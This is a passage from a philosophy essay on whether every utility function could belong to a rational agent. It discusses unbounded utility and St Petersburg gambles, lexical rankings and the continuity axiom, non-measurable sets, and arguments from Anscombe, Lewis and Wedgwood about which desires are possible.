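Tove ranks sums of money exactly as Lin does, but where Lin's utility is *u*, hers is *u*/(1 + *u*). This number gets larger as *u* gets larger, so every outcome keeps its place, but it never reaches 1. (If some utilities are negative, *u*/(1 + |*u*|) does the same job.) For Tove, the expected utility of the gamble is

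1/3 + 1/5 + 1/9 + 1/17 + … ≈ 0.76.

A sure prize of about 3.2 on Lin's scale has the same utility for her, so she would pay about $3.20 for a ticket.

Tove also has no reason to avoid information. Suppose she can have either A or B, without any extra payments. If she has to choose now, each is worth about 0.76 to her. Getting $2 is worth only 0.67 to her, so if she can first find out what B pays, she will take A if B pays $2 and B if it pays more. This plan is worth about 0.81.

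She satisfies the countable principle because her expected utility for an option is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities on the supposition of each event. If B does at least as well as A on every supposition, B's average can't be lower than A's. Lin can't compare the tickets this way, since neither has a finite average.

Since we can rescale any unbounded function in this way, the argument against Lin is compatible with ranking permissivism for every ranking that real numbers can represent. It is also compatible with propositional permissivism, which needs only utilities of 0 and 1, and with weak permissivism, because Tove distinguishes any two outcomes that Lin does. The argument counts only against strong permissivism. If exactly the bounded utility functions are rational, then the constants are rational, and so is any function we get by adding, rescaling or multiplying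 rational ones, but unbounded functions are irrational.

Tove is much more cautious than Lin, however. To Tove, $1,000 for certain is worth about 0.999, so she would refuse to exchange it for a 99.8% chance of any sum. She is less cautious if we use *u*/(1,000,000 + *u*) instead. Her utilities then rise almost in proportion to Lin's up to several thousand dollars, and she would pay about $19 for a ticket. But this function still has a limit, and near that limit enormous gains hardly matter to her.

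### Lives and chocolate bars

The main argument for unbounded value is that such a limit is hard to accept when more important things than money are at stake. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, presents an argument from the philosopher Vann McGee, in a version about the number of happy lives. It involves four worlds:

- In the first, there is only one person, who has a happy life.
- The second is the same, except that this person also gets a chocolate bar.
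- In the third, 100*n* people are born, but all except *n* die painlessly as babies. The survivors have happy lives.
- In the fourth, all 100*n* people survive and have happy lives.

Suppose the value of happy lives has an upper limit, and measure utility in chocolate bars, so that the first world has a utility of 0 and the second a utility of 1. If *n* is large enough, the third world's utility is so close to the limit that saving the other 99*n* people adds much less than 1. An even chance of the second or third world then has higher expected utility than an even chance of the first or fourth, because an even chance of a chocolate bar adds more expected utility than an even chance of saving 99*n* more lives.

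For example, suppose *m* happy lives are worth a trillion × (1 − 1/*m*) chocolate bars. This gives human lives an enormous value at first. But if *n* is ten trillion, saving the other 990 trillion people is worth only 0.099 of a chocolate bar, which Goodsell finds ridiculous.

Goodsell gives a similar argument about groups. Suppose we would rather have an even chance of saving ten people than save one for certain. Now suppose we face this choice for *n* groups of ten, and a single coin toss would settle the gamble for all of them. The gamble seems better for each group. But if the value of *n* lives is close enough to the limit, it is better to save one person from each group than to have an even chance of saving everyone.

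McGee's own version is about one person's future. If utility is bounded, there is some date so distant that we should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. McGee finds it implausible that rationality "not only allows but demands" this. That is just what a strong permissivist would say, since she doesn't think that everyone must care without limit about the distant future, only that someone may. (The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the same paper by McGee for an argument that utility ought to be bounded.)

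Russell and Isaacs take these examples seriously. They also discuss Methuselah, a character from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. They think his preferences seem fine, but that he would have all of Lin's problems. They end the paper unsure what to think.

Another argument for unbounded value is less successful. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if value is bounded, which option is best can depend on how many people live in a distant galaxy that we can't affect. We could rule this out with a separability principle, which says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same distant population to both. But Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, shows that this principle leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives matters.

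Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Two more gambles, X and Y, depend on the result of W and an extra coin toss. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one life fewer than twice the number W creates. If it lands tails, their outcomes are swapped. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on, which is one life fewer than W at each probability. So W is better than X and better than Y. If we run W both here and in a distant galaxy, separability implies that this is better than running X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, so the two plans create the same total number of lives however the coins land.

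Separability would therefore have to be restricted before it could support unbounded value. McGee's argument relies only on the judgement that saving so many lives matters more than a chocolate bar, so it doesn't need separability.

### Decision theory without the countable principle

Goodsell agrees with Russell and Isaacs that unbounded utility and the Countable Sure-Thing Principle conflict, but explores what happens if we give up the principle. The conflict appears even with a single series of coin tosses. Suppose one St Petersburg gamble starts from the first toss and another starts from the second. They offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good.

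Suppose we learn that, after the first toss, it took another *n* tosses to get heads. The second gamble then pays 2^*n*. The first gamble pays 2 if the first toss was heads and 2^(*n*+1) if it was tails, for an average of 2^*n* + 1. So the first gamble is better whatever *n* is, and by the countable principle it is better overall.

Goodsell proposes a theory that keeps most of standard decision theory. In this theory, any two options are comparable, Savage's finite principle holds, and shifting probability from worse outcomes to better ones makes an option better. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with unbounded utility. The published version, *Decision theory unbound* (2024), presents the theory as a way to accept unbounded utility in ethics.

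The proof starts from a simpler theory that allows some options to be incomparable. We choose a cap, treat every utility above it as equal to the cap (and every utility below minus the cap as equal to minus the cap), and calculate expected utilities. One option counts as at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high for every cap above a certain size. With a cap of 1,024, the St Petersburg gamble has an expected utility of 11. If we add 1 to every prize, this rises to about 11.998. The improved gamble also has the higher expected utility at every larger cap, so this method ranks it above the original, although both have infinite expected utility without a cap.

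Oddly, this method ranks some gambles below a sure payoff equal to their expected utility. For example, a gamble that pays *n* with a probability of 1/2^*n* has an expected utility of 2, but with any cap it is less than 2, so the method ranks the gamble below a sure 2. Goodsell's principles therefore don't imply that people should maximise expected utility whenever it is finite. They imply this only for options with finitely many possible outcomes. Goodsell thinks we should doubt the more general rule anyway, because the natural argument for it relies on the countable principle.

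### From what is good to what is rational

Goodsell's arguments are mainly about what is morally good, whereas strong permissivism is about what a rational agent could value. Connecting the two requires a further premise, for example that a rational agent could value outcomes in proportion to how good they are. Spencer's argument about adding one more person to a population used a weaker premise, that it is rational to prefer the better of two worlds. That premise isn't enough here, because Tove's function could also rank every better world above every worse one.

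Russell separates the claim that some outcomes are extremely good from the claim that a tiny chance of them is worth a large sacrifice. Someone could hold that a million happy lives are a million times as good as one, but deny that the utilities we should use for decisions under risk rise in the same proportion. On this view, goodness has no limit but rational utility does. Because McGee's argument is about gambles, it challenges this view too.

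We could avoid the premise by applying Goodsell's principles directly to preferences. Goodsell notes that Savage, James Joyce and others take principles of this kind to govern all coherent preferences. The consistency proof would then show that an agent can have unbounded utilities and satisfy all of Goodsell's principles. But Russell and Isaacs would say that coherent preferences must also satisfy the countable principle, and the proof can't settle whether they are right.

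### Agents who never expect the gamble

A strong permissivist might accept the countable principle and say that an agent with unbounded utilities is rational as long as she never thinks she could face a St Petersburg gamble. Jeffrey thought anyone who offers the gamble must be lying, because nobody has an unlimited bank, and he said the same about prizes of happy years.

Goodsell objects that the problem arises even if payment isn't guaranteed. Suppose the chance that the bookmaker pays a prize of 2^*n* is only 1/*n*. The expected utility is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which still grows without limit. If the chance is instead 1/*n*², the sum is about 1.64. So the expected utility is finite only if the agent's trust in large promises falls quickly enough, and Jeffrey gives no reason to think it must.

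Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) starts from the idea that knowledge should guide action and that we know a great deal. Goodsell says that Hong and Martin Smith both hold that whatever we know has a probability of 1, and that we always know some limit on how good or bad our options could turn out. If you know that a coin won't land the same way 100 times in a row, the probability that it will is exactly 0, and the gamble has a finite value.

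Goodsell doubts both claims. Even if you know beforehand that the run won't happen, you seem to become more certain when an early toss breaks it. Goodsell also imagines a dart thrown at a board with infinitely many separate regions, each with some chance of being hit. If the prize for each region is 1 divided by the probability of hitting it, every region adds 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite again. It isn't clear why our knowledge of where the dart might land should prevent anyone from offering these prizes.

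In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Smith argues that we may ignore some risks, as most people ignore the risk of causing a fatal accident on a short drive to the shops. In the simplest version, we ignore any outcome with a probability below some threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, only the first nine prizes of the St Petersburg gamble count, so the gamble is worth about 9. Smith thinks this version has serious problems and prefers a measure of risk that isn't a probability. But in setting out the simple version, Smith leaves open whether people may also take the small risks into account. If they may, a rational person with unbounded utilities could still end up like Lin.

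How much of the strong claim this escape saves depends on which credences we allow. On the free-credence reading, each unbounded function needs only one possible rational person who has it, and her credences can keep her expected utilities finite. For example, she might give a credence of 3/4^*n* to an outcome with utility 2^*n*, for an expected utility of 3. She must give no credence to an honest offer of the St Petersburg gamble, since even one chance in a trillion of receiving it would make her expected utility infinite. On the any-credence reading, the escape works only if no rational person could give such an offer any credence. Hong's and Smith's claims about knowledge might support this, but Jeffrey's remark about banks doesn't.

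Savage's theory excludes unbounded utility functions on both readings. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) explains that an agent in this theory has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, and that there are infinitely many mutually exclusive events she doesn't treat as impossible. If her utilities were unbounded, some of these assignments would be St Petersburg gambles, and she would have to rank them even if she were certain nobody would ever offer her one. A permissivist can reply that rational people needn't have preferences about options they are certain they will never have. Russell and Isaacs probably wouldn't accept this, since they think the preferences of merely possible people matter and that we can judge Lin by the plans she endorses, even if she never carries them out.

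## Rankings that no real-valued function represents

We could replace Lin's unbounded utility function with Tove's bounded one because real numbers can represent the ranking they share. But real numbers cannot represent some other rankings, such as Olga's. She prefers any world where she is taller to any where she is shorter, regardless of her wealth in either. If her height is the same in two worlds, she prefers the one where she is richer. Such a ranking is called lexical, or lexicographic, because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

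Olga's ranking is complete and transitive, so ranking permissivism implies that a rational agent could have it. Strong permissivism implies nothing about her.

### Why the real numbers run out

In the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, Dean (2015) gives a proof that needs only two levels of the less important good. Suppose Olga is either poor or rich, her height is anywhere from 150 to 200 cm, and some real-valued function *u* represents her ranking.

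1. At every height she would rather be rich than poor, so *u*(*h*, rich) is greater than *u*(*h*, poor). Each height therefore has its own interval of values between these two numbers.
2. Intervals for different heights don't overlap. Olga would rather be poor at 181 cm than rich at 180 cm, so the whole interval for 181 cm lies above the one for 180 cm. The same is true of any two heights, however close.
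3. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a fraction of whole numbers such as 3/7. If we pick one from each interval, different heights get different rational numbers.
4. We can put all the rational numbers in a single list, for example by ordering fractions by the sum of their numerator and denominator and following each with its negative. So we could list all the heights too.
5. But no list contains every height. Given any list, we can write down a height that differs from the first one in its first decimal place, from the second in its second decimal place, and so on. That height isn't on the list.

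So there is no such function. The proof depends on a continuum of heights. If heights came only in whole millimetres, we could represent Olga's ranking by her height in millimetres, plus 0.5 if she is rich. Dean also proves that if we can put the worlds in a list, even an infinite one, real numbers can represent every complete and transitive ranking of them.

A ranking with jumps can still be represented by a real-valued function. Jonas wants only to be at least 180 cm tall, so his ranking jumps at that height, and the numbers 0 and 1 represent it. Olga's ranking has, at every height, a jump between being poor and being rich, and that is too many jumps for the real numbers to accommodate.

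### The continuity axiom

Under risk, a related pattern causes trouble even with three worlds. Suppose Olga compares lotteries by her expected height, and looks at her expected wealth only if the expected heights are equal. Consider these worlds:

- A: she is 180 cm tall and rich.
- B: she is 180 cm tall and poor.
- C: she is 179 cm tall and poor.

The numbers 2, 1 and 0 represent her ranking of the worlds, but no real numbers represent her preferences between lotteries. Any lottery with some chance of C, however small, has an expected height below 180 cm, so she prefers B to it. This violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, which requires some lottery between A and C to be exactly as good as B. If the three worlds had utilities *a*, *b* and *c*, a lottery between A and C with a chance of (*b* − *c*)/(*a* − *c*) of A would have an expected utility of *b*.

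If heights form a continuum, anyone who shares Olga's ranking of worlds must violate one of the four axioms, however she compares lotteries. Her best world is being rich at 200 cm and her worst is being poor at 150 cm. If she satisfied all four axioms, we could use von Neumann and Morgenstern's method to measure the utility of every other world by a lottery between these two. Those utilities would be real numbers that represent her ranking, but we have just seen that no real numbers can. So a moderate Humean who thinks rationality demands all four axioms has to give up ranking permissivism.

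### Is it irrational to refuse every small risk?

Defenders of continuity point out that people cross the street to pick up a banknote despite the small risk of being killed. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) reply in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that although most of us accept such risks, this doesn't settle whether people who refuse them must be unreasonable. Stefánsson adds in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that the danger may not even occur to people as they cross.

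Some violations of continuity look sensible. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, describes a patient who will die within weeks without surgery. The operation will either give her a long and happy life or kill her at once. She thinks a long life is so much better that a few more weeks don't matter, so she would have the operation at any chance of success, however small. Lehmann doesn't object to patients who would insist on some minimum chance, but doesn't think we can dismiss this one as irrational.

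A better objection is that repeated refusals can add up to a bad trade. Suppose someone turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of death. She has given up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about one in a million, a risk she might have thought well worth taking for that much money. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that a single refusal can be reasonable even if refusing as a general policy would not be. Olga doesn't need this answer, because she would also refuse the million dollars if it came with a one-in-a-million risk of losing a centimetre. Her separate refusals therefore don't add up to anything she regrets.

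The philosopher Larry Temkin tried to derive continuity from small steps. His example is a series of incomes that falls from over a million dollars a year to nothing, one dollar at a time. It seems that a large enough chance of gaining a dollar could always make up for a risk of losing one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find that Temkin's proof assumes what it sets out to prove, but they offer a better one. Take five outcomes, *a* to *e*, each slightly worse than the one before, and suppose that each of the middle three is exactly as good as an even chance of its two neighbours. Then:

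- *b* is as good as an even chance of *a* or *c*.
- Replacing *c* with an even chance of *b* or *d*, and then *d* with an even chance of *c* or *e*, gives a lottery with a 1/2 chance of *a*, 1/4 of *b*, 1/8 of *c* and 1/8 of *e*.

So *b* is as good as a lottery that risks the worst outcome and can at best yield something slightly better than *b*. In a series with a million steps, that risk is tiny but not zero.

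Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the assumption about small steps. Somewhere in the series, incomes stop being satisfactory, and a person who is sure of a satisfactory life may refuse any risk of falling below that line for one more dollar. The line is vague, so we can't point to a step where the assumption clearly fails. They compare the assumption to the principle that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, which also seems true at every step and leads to an absurd conclusion. This reply will appeal only to people who think it can be rational to care a lot about crossing a line, as Jonas does.

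The argument doesn't apply to Olga in the same way, because she can lose wealth a dollar at a time forever without losing any height. A critic can say that losing a thousandth of a millimetre is also a slight loss, and that it is absurd to refuse a fortune to avoid it. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this feature of lexical rankings hard to accept. But this is an objection to how much Olga cares about height compared with wealth. Someone who agrees with Hume about ends needs a different reason to call her irrational, and neither the street nor the series of incomes provides one.

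### Lists of numbers and infinitesimals

We can still represent Olga's preferences with something other than single real numbers. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947, and Melvin Hausner and Robert Thrall developed the idea in 1954. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states Hausner's main theorem. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if we can give every outcome a list of numbers, average the lists entry by entry to evaluate lotteries, and compare the results lexically. If the agent also satisfies continuity, one number per outcome is enough.

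For Olga, the list is her height followed by 1 if she is rich and 0 if she is poor. World B is (180, 0). A lottery with a 99% chance of A and a 1% chance of C averages to (179.99, 0.99), which is worse than B because its first entry is lower.

Another method uses infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, obtains them by adding a new number *c* to the real numbers and requiring it to be greater than each of them. Any finite collection of these requirements is consistent with ordinary arithmetic, since some real number satisfies them all. A theorem of logic then implies that some number system meets every requirement and still obeys the ordinary laws of arithmetic. In that system, *ε* = 1/*c* is infinitesimal.

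We can now give Olga a utility of height + *ε* × wealth. At 180 cm with £1,000, her utility is 180 + 1,000*ε*, which is more than 180 but less than every real number above 180, such as 180.001. Step 3 of Dean's proof fails for this function because no rational number lies between 180 and 180 + 1,000*ε*, so the proof doesn't exclude it.

Whichever representation we choose, Olga's wealth will hardly ever affect what she does. Suppose one job pays a million pounds more than another but slightly increases her risk of a back injury, lowering her expected height by a billionth of a millimetre. She turns it down. Wealth can decide a choice only if the expected heights are exactly equal, and almost anything she does could slightly affect her health, and so her expected height. She will therefore nearly always choose like Lina, who values every centimetre equally and doesn't care about wealth.

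Making the more important concern all-or-nothing doesn't help. Someone might put being alive first and money second, where being alive has no degrees. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, her probability of survival still comes in degrees, so the slightest difference in it outweighs any amount of money. She would never cross the street, even for £5 million, if crossing made her slightly less likely to survive.

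Lehmann proposes a theory in which minor concerns count for even less. Suppose two lotteries offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, but the second also gives the losers a free magazine. If the magazine's value is infinitesimal compared with the holiday's, an agent who follows this theory is indifferent between the lotteries, even though she prefers a magazine to nothing. She therefore violates the independence axiom. Olga, who satisfies it, would take the second lottery.

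If Olga's preferences can be rational, some rational agents have no real-valued utility function and so aren't represented in *R*, the set of rational utility functions. This doesn't refute strong permissivism, which is only the claim that every real-valued function is in *R*. If her preferences can't be rational, ranking permissivism is false but strong permissivism may still be true. The earlier symbolic version of ranking permissivism is false whether or not she is rational, because it requires a function in *R* that orders the worlds as she does, and no such function exists. Weak permissivism doesn't depend on her case, because Lina values any two heights differently, and somebody who cares only about money distinguishes being rich from being poor at the same height.

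### A set of heights with no length

Viktor's utility function, by contrast, gives every world a real number, but it often has no expected value. He wants only that his height belong to a certain set *V*, so his utility is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The expected value is often missing because of the way *V* is scattered among the other heights.

To construct *V*, take all the heights from 150 cm up to but not including 200 cm, and put two heights in the same family if they differ by a rational number of centimetres. Then pick one height from each family. The heights we picked make up *V*. (There are infinitely many families and no rule for choosing, so we have to assume that such a selection exists, as mathematicians usually do.)

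We now shift *V* upwards by each rational number of centimetres below 50, starting again from 150 cm whenever a height reaches 200 cm. This gives an infinite list of copies of *V* that don't overlap and together contain every height in the range. If *V* had a length, all the copies would have the same length, and their lengths would add up to 50 cm. But the total would be zero if the length of *V* were zero, and infinite if it were more than zero. So *V* has no length, not even zero. Mathematicians call such a set non-measurable.

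Suppose Viktor spreads his credence evenly over the heights, so that his credence in any range is its length divided by 50. His expected utility is his credence that his height is in *V*, which is undefined because *V* has no defined length. But if he is certain of his exact height, his expected utility is 1 if that height is in *V* and 0 if it isn't. It is also defined if he divides his credence among finitely many heights. For example, if he has a credence of 0.3 in a height in *V* and 0.7 in a height outside it, his expected utility is 0.3.

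Viktor may have no principled way to pick a credence for *V*. Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, imagines a fair spinner with a lamp that lights only if the pointer stops in a set of this kind, and finds no principled reason to choose any particular credence that the lamp will light. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne, in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances*, suggest using a range of probabilities instead of a single number, which for the spinner is the range from 0 to 1. A range like this would tell Viktor very little, since 0 and 1 are also the utilities of his worst and best worlds.

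Dorr also thinks such ranges give the wrong results when we learn from experience. Suppose a coin toss determines whether you get the strange spinner or an ordinary one whose lamp lights on a third of the rim. The lamp then lights on 10 of 30 spins. You should surely become more confident that you have the ordinary spinner. But if the probability of this sequence on the strange spinner could be anything from 0 to 1, the lower end of your probability range for having the ordinary one falls from 1/2 to about five in a billion. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, argues that in three-dimensional space the proposal also conflicts with a set of natural principles about comparative probability, including the transitivity of "at most as probable as".

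Viktor might instead give up the rule that credences add up over infinite lists. Stefan Banach showed that he could then spread his credences evenly and still assign one to every set of heights. His credence in *V* would have to be 0. A hundred copies of *V* don't overlap, so each can have a credence of at most 1/100, and the same argument works for any larger number. He would give every copy a credence of 0 while being certain that one of them contains his height.

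Suppose we keep the rule, and a rational agent must have an expected utility for each of her options. Then Viktor's function may be rational on the free-credence reading of strong permissivism, because someone who is certain of her height under each option could have it. It isn't rational on the any-credence reading, as long as evenly spread credence is rational.

Rescaling helped Lin, but it doesn't help Viktor. His ranking has only two levels, so every utility function that represents it gives one number to the heights in *V* and another to the rest, and no such function has an expected value under the same credences. So if nobody could rationally have his utility function, ranking permissivism is also false, and so is propositional permissivism, since being in *V* is all that Viktor wants.

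The weak claim can still be true because we don't need a function like Viktor's to distinguish two worlds. Lina's function distinguishes any two heights and has an expected value however her credence is spread over the range. Suppose the rational utility functions on heights were exactly the bounded ones that have an expected value under evenly spread credence. They would meet all the conditions of the earlier proof for finitely many worlds. Weak permissivism would then be true of heights and strong permissivism false, and Viktor's function would be among those excluded.

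## Whether an agent with a given utility function could exist

Viktor's utility function is a problem because it often has no expected value, not because his height is a silly thing to care about. We can also ask whether there are utility functions that nobody could have. If so, strong permissivism is false.

### A saucer of mud

In her book *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who wants a saucer of mud but can say nothing about what is desirable in having it. *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (Lenman 2005) quotes her as saying that to claim to want a thing without any such description "is to deprive the word of sense". On her view, as *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) explains, people can only want what they see as good in some respect. They may be wrong that the thing has the good feature they see in it, but that feature must really be a good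 one.

If Anscombe is right, nobody has the utility function that assigns 1 to worlds where one has a saucer of mud and 0 to all others. Propositional permissivism would then be false, and so would the strong claim.

Anscombe's evidence comes from how we explain our actions. Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations* gives the example of a farmer who goes to market to buy a Jersey cow because a farm like his could do with one. It would be absurd to ask what good there is in something he could do with, so the explanation stops there. But Gosling doubts that every explanation ends this way. A man on holiday looks for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If we ask what is good about breakfast, he may say that it's pleasant or keeps him going, but he had never thought about that, so it isn't why he was looking. If we count being breakfast as a way of being desirable, we have to count being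 lunch too, and then it's hard to see why being a saucer of mud shouldn't count.

Lenman thinks that Anscombe confuses two kinds of unintelligible desire. We may not understand why someone wants a thing, or we may not understand what he wants. If a man in a restaurant says he wants a fish, he means he wants to eat one, and if he says it on a river bank with a rod in his hand, he means he wants to catch one. We can tell because we know what people usually want. That knowledge doesn't help if he says he wants a saucer of mud. But if he says he wants somebody to bring him one and put it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, which is why we find him so strange.

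This reply suits permissivists well. Because a utility function covers complete worlds, it leaves no doubt about what would satisfy the agent.

Lenman thinks reasons emerge from large, stable patterns of desire, and he concedes that a creature whose only desire was to go on eating plankton would probably never form the concept of a reason. If rational agents need that concept, this is a problem for propositional permissivism, which requires agents who want one thing and nothing else. The problem would be the same for someone who wanted only to be free from pain, so it doesn't count against a desire for mud in particular. A man with a thousand ordinary desires could also have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, and he would value two worlds differently if they differed only in whether he got it.

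### Desires that fit the same behaviour

David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) gives a deeper reason to think there are limits on what people can want. On Lewis's account, part of what makes it true that someone has certain beliefs and desires is that they fit her behaviour. An interpretation consists of a credence function and a utility function, and it fits if, whatever evidence she received, she would do what maximises expected utility according to those functions.

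The trouble is that too many interpretations fit. Suppose Rosa can put a coin in a charity's tin or keep it. A child in another country will either eat or go hungry, and Rosa will never find out which. Here are two interpretations of her, with her credences on the supposition that she gives or keeps the coin:

| Rosa's act | The child | Ordinary credence | Ordinary utility | Bizarre credence | Bizarre utility |
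|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Eats | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gives | Goes hungry | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Keeps | Eats | 0.2 | 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keeps | Goes hungry | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |

On the ordinary interpretation, giving has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9 and keeping has 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she gives. On the bizarre one, she wants the child to go hungry and thinks her coin will help bring this about. The expected utilities are again 9 and 2, so she still gives.

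We got the bizarre interpretation by swapping the numbers assigned to worlds in which Rosa has the same evidence and does the same things. Lewis points out that such a swap never affects fit. Asking Rosa what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour, and on Lewis's account we interpret people's words through their beliefs and desires.

So Lewis adds a presumption that people have the beliefs and basic desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. For example, we should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life if they were born on any day but Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday. For Lewis, what someone desires is partly a matter of which interpretation does best overall, so the presumption is more than a rule of thumb for guessing at hidden facts, and Rosa has no secret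 wish for the child to starve.

This makes bizarre desires harder to have, but it doesn't exclude them. Lewis compares them with "quaddition", which is like addition except that the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers is large enough. He says someone could decide to quadd, perhaps to tease philosophers, but "you have to go out of your way". Similarly, a woman born on a Monday might give up anything to survive from her 4,001st week to the end of her 4,002nd, and then refuse all medicine. An ordinary desire for a long life would not explain this behaviour well.

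Now suppose that Rosa has excellent evidence that the charity feeds children, but she keeps her coin and pays other people to keep theirs. We could interpret her as wanting children to go hungry and having sensible beliefs, or as being kind and believing, against all her evidence, that the charity starves them. Both interpretations fit her behavior equally well, but the presumption now counts against the desires in the first and the beliefs in the second. The first may well be the better interpretation. If so, an agent with that malicious utility function could exist, and strong permissivism requires nothing more on the free-credence reading.

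Lewis's presumption does seem to exclude a bizarre utility function combined with bizarre credences that hide it. This exclusion could matter on the any-credence reading, if the credences could be rational. But there may be exceptions even here. Elliott (2023) emphasises in *Radical Misinterpretation* that Lewis identified desires with inner states and interpreted each state by what it typically does in creatures of the same kind. If Rosa is in a state that makes most people behave maliciously, she could have malicious desires although nothing in her behaviour supports attributing them to her.

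According to Elliott, Lewis wrote in 1994 that "a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". But he described the limits on basic desires as presumptive, and he called them limits of rationality only in an unusually broad sense. If we say that nobody could want the mud because the desire would be so unreasonable, we are relying on something like Parfit's objection to arbitrary concerns.

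### Wedgwood on measuring preferences

Lewis worries that many utility functions fit the same person. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood argues that if followers of Hume are right about what preferences are, even a perfectly rational person may have preferences that no utility function measures. Wedgwood considers several accounts of what a preference might be.

Suppose preferences are likings. A woman can like a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous. In one way she would rather see him than stay at home, and in another way she wouldn't. Mixed feelings aren't irrational, but they don't put her options in a single order. If she has an "all things considered" liking, Wedgwood thinks it must result from reasoning, so it is more like a choice or a judgement than a feeling.

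Suppose instead that to prefer one option to another is to regard the first as eligible while ruling the other out. Someone who can't decide between a career in the army and one in the church regards both as eligible. If the army then offers a second post, identical except that it pays $500 more, she rules out the first post but still regards the church as eligible. So she now "prefers" the church to the first post, though she didn't before, and no fixed utilities can explain the change.

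Finally, suppose a preference is a belief about which option is better. Someone might have a credence of 0.51 that A is better than B by 1 unit, and 0.49 that B is better by 100. She thinks A is probably better, but the sensible choice is B, whose expected goodness is higher by 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49. If we instead defined preference as higher expected goodness, it would obey the axioms. But Wedgwood says that the theory would then need only expected goodness, and we could drop preference and utility.

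The argument about careers is the easiest to answer. Wedgwood describes representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions, with an option being rational if at least one function in the set ranks it highest. Suppose the set contains two functions. Both assign 10 to the first army post and 10.5 to the better-paid one, but one assigns 12 to the church and the other assigns 8. When only the first post and the church are available, each ranks highest on one function. When all three options are available, the church ranks highest on one function and the better-paid post on the other, so the first post is no longer rational. These verdicts are right, and they require no change in the utilities. The first post becomes ineligible because the better-paid post is preferred to it, even though the church need not be.

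The case of the callous friend is less clear. A follower of Hume can say that the woman's likings are the parts of her utility function, and that the utility of an evening with her friend depends on the weight of each. She may have to think hard to discover the weights. But she could conclude that she cares more about wit than she minds callousness without believing that wit is more valuable, so her conclusion needn't be a judgement about goodness.

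Wedgwood also objects that the theorems used to derive utilities require preferences over infinitely many options, whereas human minds are finite. If utility only summarises preferences, this is a good reason to doubt that any human has an exact utility function. But strong permissivism requires only that agents with such functions be possible, and Wedgwood grants that if utility measures the strength of desires, someone could have a utility function without having preferences over infinitely many options.

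If the whole argument succeeded, no rational agent would have a utility function of the relevant kind. *R* would then be empty, and both the strong and weak claims would be false, so a critic of strong permissivism who wants to keep the weak claim could not accept the whole argument. We would have to ask instead which worlds a rational agent could believe to differ in goodness.

### Wanting not to maximise expected utility

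Some desires cause trouble because they are about the agent's own utilities. In Schwarz's earlier example, someone liked apples and also wanted not to maximise expected utility. He also considers someone with only the second desire. Suppose she assigns utility 1 to worlds where she fails to maximise expected utility in her present choice and 0 to all others. She can press a left or a right button, and she knows her own credences and desires for certain.

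1. Suppose the left button has the higher expected utility. Then pressing it would maximise expected utility, and pressing the right button wouldn't.
2. She knows this, so she is certain that the left button would frustrate her desire and the right one would satisfy it.
3. The left button is therefore worth 0 to her and the right one 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. The same reasoning rules out a higher expected utility for the right button.
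5. So if both buttons have an expected utility, they tie. Pressing either would maximise expected utility, so both are worth 0, and there is no contradiction.

This agent can't get what she wants, whichever button she presses, and adding more buttons wouldn't help. No option can be worth 1 to her. Since 1 is the highest possible value, an option worth 1 would maximise expected utility, but any option that maximises expected utility is worth 0 to her.

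It doesn't follow that she is irrational. Her preferences are coherent, and she always chooses an option with the highest expected utility. She is like someone who wants to square the circle with ruler and compass. Doing so is impossible, but wanting to isn't obviously irrational.

Unlike a desire to square the circle, her desire not to maximise expected utility could be satisfied if she were wrong about what she wants. Suppose she is certain that all she wants is to press the left button. She then thinks that pressing it would maximise expected utility and that pressing the right one wouldn't. Given her real desire, pressing the left button therefore has an expected utility of 0, and pressing the right one has an expected utility of 1. If she presses the left button, she fails to maximise expected utility and gets her wish without knowing it. She can succeed only by choosing badly, which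 is bad luck for a rational person, but it's hard to see why that should make the desire irrational.

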